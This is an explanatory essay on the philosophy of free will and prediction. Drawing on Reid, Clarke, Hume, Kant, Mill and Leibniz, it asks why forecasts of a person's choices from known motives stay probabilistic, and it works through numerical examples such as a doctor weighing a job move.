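# Why predictions of a reasoning agent's choices stay probabilistic even when its motives are known

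## What it means to foresee a choice from motives

To foresee a choice from motives is to infer what someone will do from what that person wants, fears or thinks right. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. A baker bakes tonight because customers will want bread tomorrow, and a lender makes a loan because the borrower has a reputation to protect. These inferences are usually good, but they sometimes fail. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788; modernised text, 2004) that we often reason from people's motives to their actions with great probability, but never with absolute certainty. He added that when we do so, we presume people will choose what pleases them most now or what appears to serve their real good later on.

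"Never with absolute certainty" can mean something rather weak. In the earlier *Reasoning* (1785; modernised text, 2006), Reid divided all evidence into two kinds. Demonstration, as in geometry, leaves no possibility that the conclusion is false. He called all other evidence "probable", even where nobody doubts the conclusion. Reid was as sure that there is a city called Rome as he was of anything in Euclid, yet his evidence for Rome was of the probable kind. By this standard, the forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is also only probable, so predictions of choices would not be special in being probable.

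But Reid also noticed that, in practice, people are less reliable than the laws of nature, and this difference is what needs explaining. We trust the laws of nature as if they had been proved. We also rely on people, since hardly any public or private project could go ahead otherwise, but even the best joint plan may collapse because one member did something nobody could reasonably have expected.

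Any such forecast has two steps. We do not see into other people's hearts, as Reid put it, so we first have to infer their motives from signs such as their past conduct and their talk. Then we infer the choice from the motives. The first step can obviously go wrong. The second is more puzzling, because forecasts seem to fall short even when the forecaster has the motives right.

### Clarke's series of forecasters

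Some forecasters predict better than others, and Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), an English philosopher who defended Isaac Newton's physics, arranged them in a series. The series appears in lectures that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003), he gave in 1704 and published in 1705.

In *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God* (1705; modernised text, 2013), Clarke answers the argument that if God foreknows our actions, we cannot act otherwise. He uses ordinary life to give a rough idea of how anyone could foresee an action that no chain of causes forces. A man with no influence over his neighbour can often tell beforehand what the neighbour will do. A wiser and more experienced man who knows the neighbour's disposition perfectly can tell with greater probability what he will do in given circumstances. An angel could see further ahead, and "with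 still much less degrees of error" (original wording, Christian Classics Ethereal Library). Clarke concludes that God's knowledge of free actions is more certain than the angel's by as much as God's nature is more perfect.

Clarke's wiser man knows the other man's disposition perfectly, yet Clarke says he can predict the other's choices only with greater probability. The angel still makes some errors. Only God is certain, and God may reach certainty by a different route. Clarke held that all things are to God as if they were equally present, so that for God to foreknow an action is to know it, though he admitted that we cannot explain distinctly how this works. If God's knowledge is like watching a man sign a contract rather than forecasting that he will, God's certainty does not show whether a perfect forecast from motives would be certain.

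So the series leaves open how well a finite forecaster, who has to work from motives and circumstances, could do. Errors that shrink at every step may still never get close to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that successive forecasters are wrong 20%, 10% and 5% of the time. If the rate keeps halving, it approaches zero. If the rates are instead 20%, 15% and 12.5%, with each improvement half the size of the last, the error still falls at every step but never gets below 10%. Someone who had met only the first few forecasters, and knew their records only roughly, could see that knowledge helps but would find it much harder to tell whether the error has a lower limit above zero.

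If a man does something today that nobody could have foreseen yesterday, it was still true yesterday that he would do it. Clarke called this the certainty of the event, and argued that it implies no necessity. It does not help a forecaster, because it holds whether or not anyone can know it. People often confuse it with the sense of "certain" that matters for prediction, which is that a well-informed observer could have been sure how someone would act.

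Both writers held that people have a freedom that rules out necessity, and the publisher's description of the Edinburgh edition of Reid's *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* places Reid in a tradition that Clarke prominently represented. An opponent who thinks that motives settle every choice can still agree that forecasts fall short of certainty, and attribute this to the forecaster's limitations.

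### Motives, deliberation and chance

A motive is a desire, passion or judgment that counts, for the agent (the person or thing that acts), in favour of an action. This definition is deliberately broad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* describes how Reid grouped hunger, the desire for esteem and gratitude as one sort of motive, and separated them from regard for one's good on the whole and regard for duty, which require judgment. Reid also recognised instinct and habit as sources of action. For example, a drummer has no time to decide on every beat and acts from habit instead. Habitual behaviour may be very easy to predict, but someone predicting it relies on the habit and does not need to know what the drummer is weighing up.

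A motive is distinct from the decision that follows it. Reid gives examples in *The Will* (1788; modernised text, 2004). A thirsty man badly wants to drink but decides not to for some special reason. A judge would like the criminal to live but condemns him to death. A patient finds a medicine disgusting but swallows it for his health. An observer who predicted these choices from the desire alone would have been wrong each time.

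These cases depend on what the other motives were and how strong they were. A motive's strength is how much it weighs against others in producing a choice. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that strength apart from the choice itself, and Reid was among those who raised this problem.

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against the options before choosing. Not every choice involves it. An honest man, Reid remarked, does not deliberate about whether to steal his neighbour's property, so it is safe to predict that he won't. When people do deliberate, they have some control over how. They can take a long or short time, and they can consider the question fairly or look only for arguments for the side they already favour. A forecaster who knows a person's motives beforehand may therefore still not know how the person will weigh them.

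What a person chooses after deliberating depends on how the options look to them. The apparent good is what the agent takes to be best when choosing, whether or not it is best. A man who takes a job with a failing firm because he believes it is sound is following the apparent good, and a forecaster who knows the firm's accounts but not the man's belief will predict the wrong choice. Reid also thought people commonly see the better course, approve of it, and follow the worse. So even a forecaster who knows what someone judges best on the whole has to allow for the chance that a present pleasure will look better at the moment of choice.

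Forecasts of choices can still be morally certain, meaning that we can be confident enough to act on them even though the opposite remains possible. "Moral" here has its old sense of "relating to the conduct of life". Clarke gives the example of a man in good health and sound mind, under no temptation or outside force, who judges it unreasonable to injure himself. Clarke insisted that the man has the physical power to do it, but anyone would still be right to leave him alone with knives.

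The last distinction, between uncertainty from ignorance and objective chance, matters most for what follows. Uncertainty from ignorance would vanish if the forecaster knew more. Objective chance is openness in the event itself, and it would remain even if every fact up to the choice were known. A thrown die is the usual example of uncertainty from ignorance. Reid thought that mathematicians always reason about chances from this kind of ignorance. They know a general cause that must produce one of the die's six results, but not the more immediate cause that determines which one.

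One can picture the difference by replaying the same choice with everything before it unchanged. If all the uncertainty comes from ignorance, every replay ends the same way, but the forecaster does not know which way. If the choice involves objective chance, replays can end differently. The parties to the eighteenth-century dispute saw it in much the same way. Reid agreed with an opponent that the whole doctrine of necessity would follow if the same circumstances invariably had the same results, but he denied that anyone had proved they do.

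Nobody can replay a human choice, except in thought. Nor do statistics settle the matter. If 63 of 100 people in similar positions take a job, it may be that each had a 63% chance of taking it. It may equally be that 63 of them were bound to take it and 37 bound to refuse, because of differences that the statistician did not record. The figure is the same in both cases. (Random utility models, which economists use to put probabilities on choices, give each option's value a fixed part and a random part, and one can read the random part either way.)

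### A doctor decides whether to move

A forecaster can know a person's motives and still be uncertain what she will choose. For example, a doctor has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but her elderly parent lives near her current home. The forecaster knows she wants the higher pay and also wants to stay near her parent.

Let the better pay be worth 6 to her and nearness be worth 4. These numbers measure how much of each good is on offer. How much each kind of good counts with her when she chooses is a separate matter, so let her put a weight *w* on pay and the remainder, 1 − *w*, on nearness, where *w* lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that she moves if the weighted value of pay is greater:

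6*w* > 4(1 − *w*), which gives 10*w* > 4, or *w* > 0.4.

The first source of uncertainty is unknown strength, since the forecaster does not know *w*. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, the chance that she moves is 0.60, because six-tenths of the range lies above 0.4.

The forecaster may also be unsure how she sees her options. Suppose there is a 25% chance she believes her parent would come with her. If she does, she expects to stay just as near her parent if she moves, so she will choose the new post whatever *w* is. She will do so even if the parent has no intention of leaving, because her choice depends on what she believes. Allowing for this unknown perception raises the chance of a move to 0.70.

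Finally, the list of motives may be incomplete. If there is a 10% chance that she has an unknown motive that would keep her at home regardless, such as a new relationship she has told nobody about, the chance falls to 0.63.

| What the forecaster allows for | Calculation | Chance that she moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown strength | 1 − 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Unknown perception as well | 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.60) | 0.70 |
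| Unknown motive as well | 0.90 × 0.70 | 0.63 |

The calculation treats the three unknowns as independent, though in real life they might not be. A doctor with a secret relationship might well be slower to persuade herself that her parent would come too. The calculation also treats nearness as worth exactly 4, which nobody could discover if Reid was right to deny that ratios can be meaningfully assigned to affections such as benevolence and self-love. He did allow that every thoughtful adult has a more or less exact scale of goods such as health, reputation and riches. The example depends only on the weaker idea that one motive can count for more or less against another.

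The motives alone contribute very little to the forecast. Suppose a second forecaster has known the doctor for years and is sure that she never lets money count for more than half, so that *w* lies between 0 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. Only a fifth of the range is now above 0.4. With the other two sources unchanged, the chance of a move drops from 0.63 to 0.36. Both forecasters list the same two motives, but they would bet on opposite outcomes. The second forecaster is somewhat like Clarke's wiser man, who knows the disposition as well as the circumstances.

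The probability changes as the forecaster learns the missing facts one at a time. If *w* is 0.5, pay outweighs nearness by 3 to 2, and only an unlisted motive could keep her from moving, so the chance that she moves is 0.90. If *w* is 0.3, nearness outweighs pay by 2.8 to 1.8, and she will move only if she believes her parent would come and has no unlisted motive to stay, which gives 0.225. Once the forecaster also learns what she believes about her parent, and then whether she has an unlisted motive, the probability is either 1 or 0.

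The prediction in the example is certain because we assumed from the start that the doctor moves whenever the weighted value of moving is greater. A real doctor may not follow that rule, so the question is what uncertainty remains once the forecaster knows how strong her motives are, how she sees her options, and that no motive is missing from the list.

Some philosophers hold that no uncertainty remains once an agent's motives are known, because all of it was ignorance. Others, including Clarke and Reid, hold that she could still choose either way, since motives influence a choice without fixing it. On another view, the weakness is in the rule the forecaster uses to infer her choice from her motives, which assumes that she will do what is reasonable given how she sees things. She may also hear of the forecast and take it into account when deciding what to do.

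## The view that full knowledge of motives would bring certainty

Some philosophers have held that when a forecaster gets the doctor's choice wrong, it is always because the forecaster did not know enough about her. On their view, a choice follows from the agent's motives, character and circumstances as reliably as a physical effect follows from its cause, so a forecaster who knew all of these would be certain. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) gave the best-known argument for this in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, section VIII of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748; modernised text, 2004).

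### Hume's argument from regularity

Hume begins with physical objects because his opponents agreed that necessity governs them. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the second move, but Hume points out that we never see a power connecting the two events. We find only that similar events regularly follow similar events, and after enough experience we expect the second when we see the first. He holds that this regularity and this expectation are all we can mean by necessity in matter, so if voluntary actions have both features, they are necessary in the only sense we understand.

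Hume appeals to history and common experience to show that human actions are regular. Ambition, avarice, friendship and public spirit have moved people in every age, and he thinks we could learn most of what we want to know about the Greeks and Romans by studying the French and English. If a traveller described a nation without avarice or ambition, we would call him a liar as confidently as if he had reported centaurs. Hume accepts that people may act differently in the same circumstances because they differ in character, prejudices and opinions, but he thinks these differences also follow patterns. Custom and education shape people, their inclinations change gradually with age, and each person's character is steady enough for acquaintances to learn it.

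We also constantly infer what other people will do. A poor craftsman takes his goods to market expecting to find buyers. A manufacturer counts on his workers as much as on his tools, and would be equally surprised if either failed him. Hume also describes a prisoner without money or influence, who finds the gaoler's obstinacy as much of an obstacle as the walls. If he tries to escape, he works on the stone and iron, because the gaoler is less likely to give way. When the guards take him to the scaffold, he foresees that they will refuse to let him go, that the executioner will strike, and that he will die. Some of these events are choices and others are physical, but he is equally sure of them all.

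Hume recognizes that some of these forecasts are better than others. He is sure that an honest and wealthy friend who visits him will not stab him for his silver inkstand, though he admits that a sudden frenzy could seize the friend, just as an earthquake could bring down the house. He is surer still that the friend will not hold his hand in the fire until it burns away. In the *Enquiry* he uses "proof" for arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt, and "probability" for weaker evidence. He was revising the English philosopher John Locke's division of all arguments into demonstrative and probable, because under that division it is only probable that all men must die.

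The fire example is imperfect. By the traditional account, Thomas Cranmer, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, held his right hand in the flames at his execution in 1556 because he had signed his recantations with it. But he had announced that he would do this, and anyone who knew his motive could have predicted it, as Hume would expect.

Hume concludes that our actions are as necessary as physical events. He still thinks we are free, because by liberty he means only the power to act or not act as we will, which everyone who is not in chains has. Millican (2010), in *Hume's Determinism*, notes that encyclopedias and textbooks usually treat Hume as a model compatibilist, someone who thinks we can be free even if earlier causes determine everything we do.

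### Exceptions and hidden causes

People often surprise us, and Hume grants that some actions seem to have no regular connection with any known motive. He replies that physical things surprise us too. A peasant whose watch stops can only say that it does not always go right. A watchmaker knows that the spring always pushes the wheels in the same way, and looks for something that stopped them, such as a grain of dust. Doctors reason similarly when a medicine fails. They know the body is complicated and hides many of its workings, so they do not conclude that it has stopped obeying laws.

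Hume asks us to treat people in the same way. An obliging man gives a peevish answer because he has a toothache or has not had his dinner. A dull man is unusually lively because he has just had good luck. Someone who knew these details would have been much less surprised. Sometimes nobody can explain an action, not even the person who did it. Hume compares human character to the weather, which we suppose to follow steady principles although we cannot easily discover them.

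A toothache can make an obliging man reply sharply by shortening his temper, but it isn't a motive, because he doesn't weigh it as a reason to be rude. So a forecaster with a complete list of someone's motives could still miss causes that matter. Hume's observer, who could infer all our actions, knows every circumstance of our situation and temper, as well as the most secret springs of our disposition. The certainty Hume has in mind depends on knowing all of this, and motives are only part of it.

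In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. Nothing would be uncertain to it. If Laplace was right, it could work out what the doctor will do from the movements of atoms, without considering what she wants. So earlier causes may fully determine our choices even if our motives are a rather poor guide to them.

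If every surprise has a hidden cause, chance is only "a mere negative word", as Hume put it, and names no real power in nature. We still have to forecast as if chance were real. For example, opium does not put every patient to sleep. Scientists suppose that something interfered when it fails, but until they find out what, they can only go by the record. If opium had worked on, say, 90 of 100 patients, we would expect it to work on the next with about 90% confidence. Hume noticed that we reason about the outcome as if we had never heard of hidden causes, so the success of such forecasts is not evidence that hidden causes exist.

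### Whether regularity proves hidden causes

Hume argues for hidden causes by induction. He writes that when an event surprises philosophers, they notice that it may have a hidden cause. They examine some of these events closely and find such causes. From several of these cases they form the maxim that every effect follows necessarily from its cause, including effects that nobody has explained. The induction gives the maxim some support but does not prove it, because the unexplained events might be the ones that have no determining cause.

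Hidden causes are also easier to confirm in watches than in people. Millican's *What Hume Really Thought about Causation* attributes to Hume the view that systematic investigation can discover such causes. A watchmaker can remove the dust and see the watch start, then put it back and see the watch stop. Nobody can take away the man's toothache and ask him the same question again with everything else unchanged. Plenty of people with toothache answer politely, and this man may have done so himself an hour earlier. The toothache may have made a rude answer more likely without making it certain. Learning about it afterwards does not show that someone who had known beforehand could have been sure of the answer.

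Hume replies that we accept the same inference about bodies. Doctors have not found the cause every time a medicine fails either, but they still believe there is one. Anyone who agrees with them about medicines but denies that choices have hidden causes needs to explain the difference. This was a strong reply in 1748, when almost everyone assumed that matter obeys exact laws. Reid answered, however, that free agents would act just as regularly.

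The reply is weaker today because physicists no longer agree that every physical event has a cause that fixes it. On a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when a particular radioactive atom will decay. This does not show that human choices involve objective chance, but Hume's opponent no longer has to treat minds as the only exception to determinism.

Regularity is also not the same as certainty. Hume defines necessity by constant conjunction, yet much of his evidence concerns what people usually do. A craftsman who finds buyers on 95 market days out of 100 has good reason to go to market, whether hidden causes or objective chance explain the other five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* points out that Hume's opponents wanted agents to have genuine alternatives in the same causal conditions, and that his new definition of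 necessity does not satisfy them. They could accept everything he said about markets and gaolers and still believe that an agent might choose differently under the same conditions.

### Kant's comparison with an eclipse

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) reached the same conclusion about prediction without relying on observed regularity. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if we could see deeply enough into a man's mind to know all his motives, even the smallest, and also knew every outside event that could affect them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse of the sun or moon.

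Kant's reason is that an action is an event in time, and every event in time follows necessarily from what came before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* (2010) explains that, in his view, nature's most general laws come from our own understanding, which uses them to give order to everything we experience. He therefore does not infer the necessity of actions from samples of behaviour. If he was right, we could never encounter an uncaused choice, however many actions we failed to explain. This fills the gap in Hume's induction, but only for readers who accept Kant's theory of knowledge.

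Kant added that the man is still free, though not in Hume's sense. He called that sort of freedom a "wretched subterfuge" and thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a clock has it too, since causes inside the clock move its hands. Kant objected that the past is no longer in my power, so if my past settles what I do now, I am not free when I do it, even if the causes include my own thoughts and desires.

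Kant's solution was to consider the same person in two ways. As he appears to himself and others, a person exists in time, and everything he does has earlier causes. But Kant held that time belongs only to the way things appear to us. As he is in himself, the person is not in time, so no earlier event determines his decision. All his actions, including the character that a forecaster would study, depend on his own free activity. Kant can therefore say both that a theft followed necessarily from earlier events and that the thief could have left it undone. He found support in conscience. A man may explain his offence by bad habits that he allowed to grow and still reproach himself for it, even if it happened long ago.

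Kant conceded that this solution is difficult and hard to explain clearly. Freedom of this kind would not affect prediction, though, because someone who had it would be exactly as predictable as someone who did not. So it cannot be why forecasts fall short, and Kant too has to blame our lack of insight.

### Mill on the tides

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed with Hume and Kant that a hypothetical forecaster who knew a person thoroughly, and knew every inducement acting on that person, could foretell his conduct as certainly as any physical event. He thought everyone already believes this. In his view, when we hesitate to say what a friend will do, we are wondering whether we know the friend or the situation well enough. We do not feel less free when people close to us know how we will act, and we sometimes resent their doubts. An honest man,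 for example, would not be pleased to learn that his friends were unsure whether he would return a lost wallet.

This shows what people believe about their friends, but their confidence can be mistaken. Mill more usefully explained why real forecasts remain so inexact even if the view is correct.

Mill compared three sciences. He wrote that astronomers have found laws that cover all the causes at work, including those that slightly disturb the planets' paths, so their science is exact. Meteorologists in his day could hardly predict anything, though nobody doubted that rain and sunshine depend on the laws of heat and vapour. The science of tides fell between the two. The attraction of the sun and moon accounts for most of a tide, and scientists can calculate this part for any coast. But the sea bed, the shoreline and the wind also affect the height and time of the tide, and nobody can measure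 or foresee all of these. Tide predictions are therefore roughly right but often slightly wrong, even though every difference between the predicted and actual tide has a cause.

Mill classed the study of human nature with the study of tides. We can predict an outcome well when it depends mainly on what most people have in common. Individuals are harder to predict, partly because we cannot foresee all the circumstances they will be in. Their responses also depend on their characters, and no two people are exactly alike because everything in a person's life helps to form his character. Even if we could one day calculate a character as astronomers calculate an orbit, we still could not make definite predictions, because "the data are never all given".

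This ignorance is much harder to remove than the kind in Hume's examples. A toothache is a single fact that the forecaster can ask about. But to know exactly how much weight the doctor gives to money, Mill's forecaster might have to know what her family lived on when she was nine. This uncertainty may therefore be permanent in practice.

### Steady averages and single cases

Mill thought statistics helped confirm the view. In a later edition he discussed the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, a follower of the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet. According to The Information Philosopher's *Henry Thomas Buckle*, Quetelet saw deterministic laws in the yearly numbers of crimes and suicides. Mill reported that in any large country the murder rate changes very little from year to year, and that the share of murders committed with each kind of weapon is nearly as steady. The London and Paris post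 offices had found that senders forgot to address almost the same proportion of letters each year.

Mill explained that every murder has both general and special causes. General causes, such as the state of education and the economy, act on the whole population and change slowly. Special causes, such as a person's temperament, companions and temptations, vary between individuals and usually matter much more in any particular murder. Across a whole country the special causes balance out, so the total depends on the general ones and stays steady. The total is therefore little help in predicting who will commit a murder, because that usually depends mostly on the special causes.

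Suppose 200 people commit murder each year in a country of 10 million. An official who forecasts 200 murderers for next year will usually be within 15% of the right number. Knowing nothing else about a particular citizen, the official can only estimate a 1 in 50,000 chance that the citizen will commit murder. If the official predicts that each citizen will not commit murder, 49,999 of every 50,000 predictions will be correct, but none will identify a murderer.

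Mill showed that invariable laws would lead to steady totals. Objective chance would too, so the totals do not verify the law that every action has causes that fix it, as Mill thought they did. Suppose that each of the 10 million people has an independent 1 in 50,000 chance of committing murder, and that nothing settles beforehand who will do it. The yearly total will then average 200, with a standard deviation of about 14 (roughly the square root of 200), and will fall between 172 and 228 in about 19 years out of 20.

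He was right, however, that the average does not force anybody to do anything. If one murderer had held back, no innocent person would have had to take his place. About the same number of people die in shipwrecks every year, but it would be absurd for a sailor to conclude that trying to save himself is pointless, since such efforts help determine that number.

### How errors should fall as knowledge grows

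If ignorance is the only obstacle, forecasting errors should shrink towards zero as forecasters learn more. The doctor moves if the weight *w* she puts on pay is above 0.4. Suppose many doctors get the same offer, their weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no mistaken beliefs or unlisted motives affect their choices. A forecaster estimates each doctor's weight, with an error equally likely to be anywhere between −*e* and *e*, and predicts a move whenever the estimate is above 0.4. The forecaster will be wrong only about doctors whose weights are within *e* of 0.4. As long as *e* is no more than 0.4, the share of wrong forecasts is *e*/2, so halving *e* halves the number of mistakes.

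If one choice in 20 instead goes against the rule by objective chance, the share of wrong forecasts becomes *e*/2 + 0.05(1 − *e*), which never falls below 5%.

| Largest error in estimating *w* | Wrong forecasts if the weights settle every choice | Wrong forecasts if 1 choice in 20 goes the other way by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 5% |

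With crude estimates, the forecaster makes many mistakes in either case, and cannot tell which case applies without knowing how crude the estimates are. With perfect estimates, the difference is plain. But an error rate stuck at 5% would not refute Hume, because his defenders could say that one doctor in 20 had something like a toothache that nobody had recorded. If forecasters started recording toothaches and the errors fell again, that would support Hume. If they kept adding new facts and the errors did not fall, his defenders could still say that the right facts were missing, and Mill gave good reasons to expect that some always will be. Measurements of how well people predict choices can therefore support the view, but it is hard to see how they could disprove it.

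## The view that motives influence a choice without fixing it

Hume's defenders can always say that a forecaster who went wrong had missed some fact. Other philosophers hold that the doctor's motives influence her choice without making it necessary, but they mean different things by this. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) thought that the doctor's reasons make her choice certain, even though it remains possible for her to choose otherwise. Clarke and Reid thought that the doctor, not her motives, causes the choice, so she can act against even a strong motive.

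The doctor would make the same choice in every replay if Leibniz was right, but she might move in one and stay in the next if Clarke and Reid were.

### Leibniz's inclining reasons

Leibniz held that nothing happens without a reason why it is so rather than otherwise, which he called the principle of sufficient reason. He also held that people are free only if they could have done something else. Garcia (2022), in *Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Inclining but not Necessitating Reasons*, quotes a letter in which Leibniz contrasts someone who can choose among several paths with someone in a narrow street between two high walls, who has only one way to go. The principle seems to conflict with this view of freedom. If the reason why the doctor moved rather than stayed was enough to guarantee that she would, she seems to have had no more choice than the person in the narrow street.

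Leibniz held that reasons incline without necessitating. They explain a choice without making the alternative impossible, by which he meant self-contradictory. It would be self-contradictory for two and three not to make five, but not for a doctor to turn down better pay, even if it is certain that she will accept it.

Leibniz said that every mind follows its strongest inclination by a "moral necessity". (This is different from moral certainty, which describes how confident a forecaster is.) According to Adams's *Moral Necessity*, lawyers of the time typically used the phrase for an obligation, several Spanish Jesuits had used it to explain why people choose as they do, and Leibniz used it in both ways. As Adams reads him, an option is chosen simply because it seems best to the person choosing, and no further mechanism, such as the movement of atoms, makes the mind choose it. Anyone predicting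 the doctor's choice in Leibniz's way has to know what looks good to her, which Laplace's intelligence could ignore.

Leibniz thinks God can work out our choices perfectly from our motives. In a passage that Garcia quotes, Leibniz says God knows how the arguments on each side will appear to someone who is deliberating, and therefore which option that person will think better and what they will "freely but certainly choose". Clarke's God may simply see our future actions, without inferring them from our motives.

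Much of what influences a choice escapes our notice. Leibniz believed that people constantly have perceptions too faint for them to be aware of. Someone leaving a house puts one foot over the threshold first and couldn't say why, but Leibniz was sure that something inclined her to do it. Adams notes that for Leibniz an infinity of unconscious factors may contribute to a single action. For example, the corridors of the new hospital may smell slightly like a school where the doctor was happy. She would not list this among her reasons, so a forecaster could not discover it by asking her.

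Leibniz therefore attributed all our uncertainty to ignorance, as Hume did a generation later. He differed from Hume only about necessity, and it is not clear that this difference is significant. Hume also thought that a billiard ball could fail to move without contradiction. If Leibniz called our choices free of necessity only because they could be otherwise without contradiction, then billiard balls would be free of it too. Garcia reports that the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called the doctrine of inclining reasons "manifestly without logical substance".

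Garcia defends Leibniz by arguing that he meant more than that staying would involve no contradiction. When the doctor deliberates, she is drawn towards staying as well as towards moving, and each inclination would lead her to act if nothing stopped it. She has no such inclination to leave medicine and join a circus, although that would involve no contradiction either. Her inclination to stay gives a better sense in which she could have stayed, because she would have done so if she had judged it best. It doesn't make her any less predictable. Garcia agrees that for Leibniz each state of a mind follows from the state before it, so given her earlier states, the doctor was certain to move.

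### Whether a mind is like a balance

In letters from 1715 and 1716, published as *A Collection of Papers* (1717), Leibniz and Clarke argued about whether motives move a mind as weights move a balance. The question grew out of a disagreement about space. In *Clarke's Second Reply*, Clarke maintained that the reason for something is often just that God willed it. If all parts of space are alike, for example, God had no reason to put the material world in one place instead of another, but he still had to put it somewhere. Clarke later gave the example of three equal particles, which God might place in the order *a*, *b*, *c* or in the reverse order.

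Leibniz replied that nobody can choose without a reason, so a wise God would never make three particles that were exactly alike. He thought experience supported him. A gentleman in the garden of Herrenhausen once said he could find two identical leaves. Princess Sophia challenged him to do it, and he searched the garden for a long time without finding any. Clarke agreed about leaves, which have many parts, but he saw no reason why the simplest particles of matter should not be exactly alike.

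Clarke then objected that Leibniz was treating motives like weights. He argued that a balance with equal weights cannot move, because it moves only when something moves it, whereas an intelligent agent can act even when the options are equal. He added that such agents move themselves, sometimes in view of strong motives and sometimes in view of weak ones.

Leibniz agreed that motives affect the mind as weights affect a balance. But weights are separate from the balance, whereas a person's motives are the person's own dispositions to act, including passions and the traces of earlier impressions as well as reasons. If the doctor followed a weak inclination instead of a strong one, she would therefore be acting against herself. She would need some other disposition to make her do it, and Leibniz had already counted all her dispositions among her motives.

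Leibniz died in November 1716, so *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply* went unanswered. In it, Clarke distinguished the motive, the impression it makes on the mind, and the action that follows. In the doctor's case, the motive is the higher salary. She cannot help finding it attractive, so she is passive in receiving the impression, but she is active in what she then does about it. Clarke thought Leibniz had confused these. He thought that on Leibniz's view we would be like a balance that could feel what was happening to it, and might believe it was moving itself when the weights were really moving it.

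Part of this dispute is about the word "motive". If it covers everything in a person that disposes him or her to act, people can hardly act against the balance of their motives, but a forecaster who relies on this has to know far more than what the person wants. Clarke used the word more narrowly, for the considerations a person has in view, and these plausibly leave the choice open. The rest is a real disagreement about whether the doctor could go either way given everything about her. Leibniz asked what could explain her going one way and not the other, and Clarke answered that she has the power to do it. Each accused the other, with some justification, of assuming what he needed to prove.

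Clarke granted that when two options really differ, the difference always determines what a perfectly wise agent will do. A forecaster who knew which option was better could therefore be certain of that agent's choice, and would have to guess only when the options were equal. Clarke denied that this determination was a real necessity. A wise being cannot act unwisely while it stays wise, but he thought this does not show whether the being is the source of its own actions. Ordinary people are harder to predict because they are not perfectly wise and may act on the weaker consideration.

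### Reid on motives as advice

Reid took Clarke's side some seventy years later and asked what sort of thing a motive is. If a man acts to get revenge, we say that revenge was his motive, but there is no object called "revenge" that pushed him. Reid concluded that motives cannot act on anything and so cannot cause our actions. He compared them to advice, which can influence a man but would be pointless unless he had the power both to follow it and not to follow it.

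His opponents, he said, needed a law for minds like Newton's law for matter, under which every action is proportional to the force of the motives and goes in the direction of that force. Newton's law holds because matter is inert and moves only when something moves it. It would hold for people only if they were inert too, which is the very thing in dispute. Reid preferred to compare contrary motives to lawyers on opposite sides of a case. The judge decides the case, so we cannot conclude from the verdict that the winning lawyer was the more powerful speaker. (Reid also complained that people who say the strongest motive always wins had given no rule for judging which motive is the strongest.)

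The judge in this comparison is the agent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid held that a free agent has power over the will itself, and can either will an action or refrain from willing it. Reid thought we have direct evidence of this power because we are conscious of making an effort when we choose. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because Clarke's imaginary balance would also feel, mistakenly, that it was moving itself.

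If motives resemble advice, a forecast of someone's choice could be good without being certain. Suppose a client has followed her solicitor's advice 19 times out of 20. The solicitor can reasonably expect her to follow it again, but the advice doesn't force her to.

Defenders of necessity replied that we could not predict people so well unless their motives determined what they did. Reid asked his readers to suppose that people are free and to consider how they would then behave. Presumably foolish people would take the immediate pleasure and wise people would wait for the greater good. People do behave this way, and we already assume that they will when we predict their actions from their motives. So the success of our predictions cannot show that people are not free, because we would expect the same success if they were free.

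We can put the argument in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks freedom and necessity are equally likely, and that on either view an honest man would return a lost wallet 98 times in 100. When the man returns the wallet, the odds remain even, because his doing so was equally likely on both views. Reid's argument is a good one, but he went on to say that it would be more reasonable to conclude from the same facts that people have liberty. That does not follow either, because behaviour that is equally likely on both views cannot favour his.

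Reid accepted that a free agent might be completely predictable. A perfect being would always act on the best motives, and Reid thought it absurd to call it unfree for that reason, because this would mean that the proper use of liberty destroys it. Human beings can also make themselves more predictable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid believed that a person's character rests largely on general resolutions, such as a resolution to be honest, which people voluntarily adopt and keep. A friend who knows about such a resolution can rely on the person to keep it.

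This also helped Reid to answer the complaint that free actions would be random, and that rewards and punishments would have no effect on free people. Someone who resists a strong passion because duty requires it is not acting on a whim. Reid also pointed out that people often break even the best laws. He thought we should expect this if punishments influence people who remain free, since the wise will heed them and the foolish often will not. But a believer in necessity can say that the fear of punishment outweighs temptation in some people and not in others, which fits the facts equally well. We can't predict from either view how many people will break a particular law without looking at the crime figures.

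### Choices between equal options

If motives settled every choice, nobody could choose between two equally attractive options. In an old story, an ass starves between two equal bundles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Reid thought it ridiculous to say that people are like this ass. A man who has to pay a shilling may have two hundred, all worth the same to him and to the person he is paying, and he takes one and pays with it without difficulty.

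Leibniz denied that the man's options could really be equal. He argued that every action is a particular action, so nobody has a sufficient reason to pay without a sufficient reason to pay in one particular way. Clarke answered that an agent may have a very good reason to do something and no reason to prefer one way of doing it. Clarke seems to be right about reasons in the ordinary sense, since owing a shilling gives the man a reason to hand over a coin but no reason to choose the third coin from the left.

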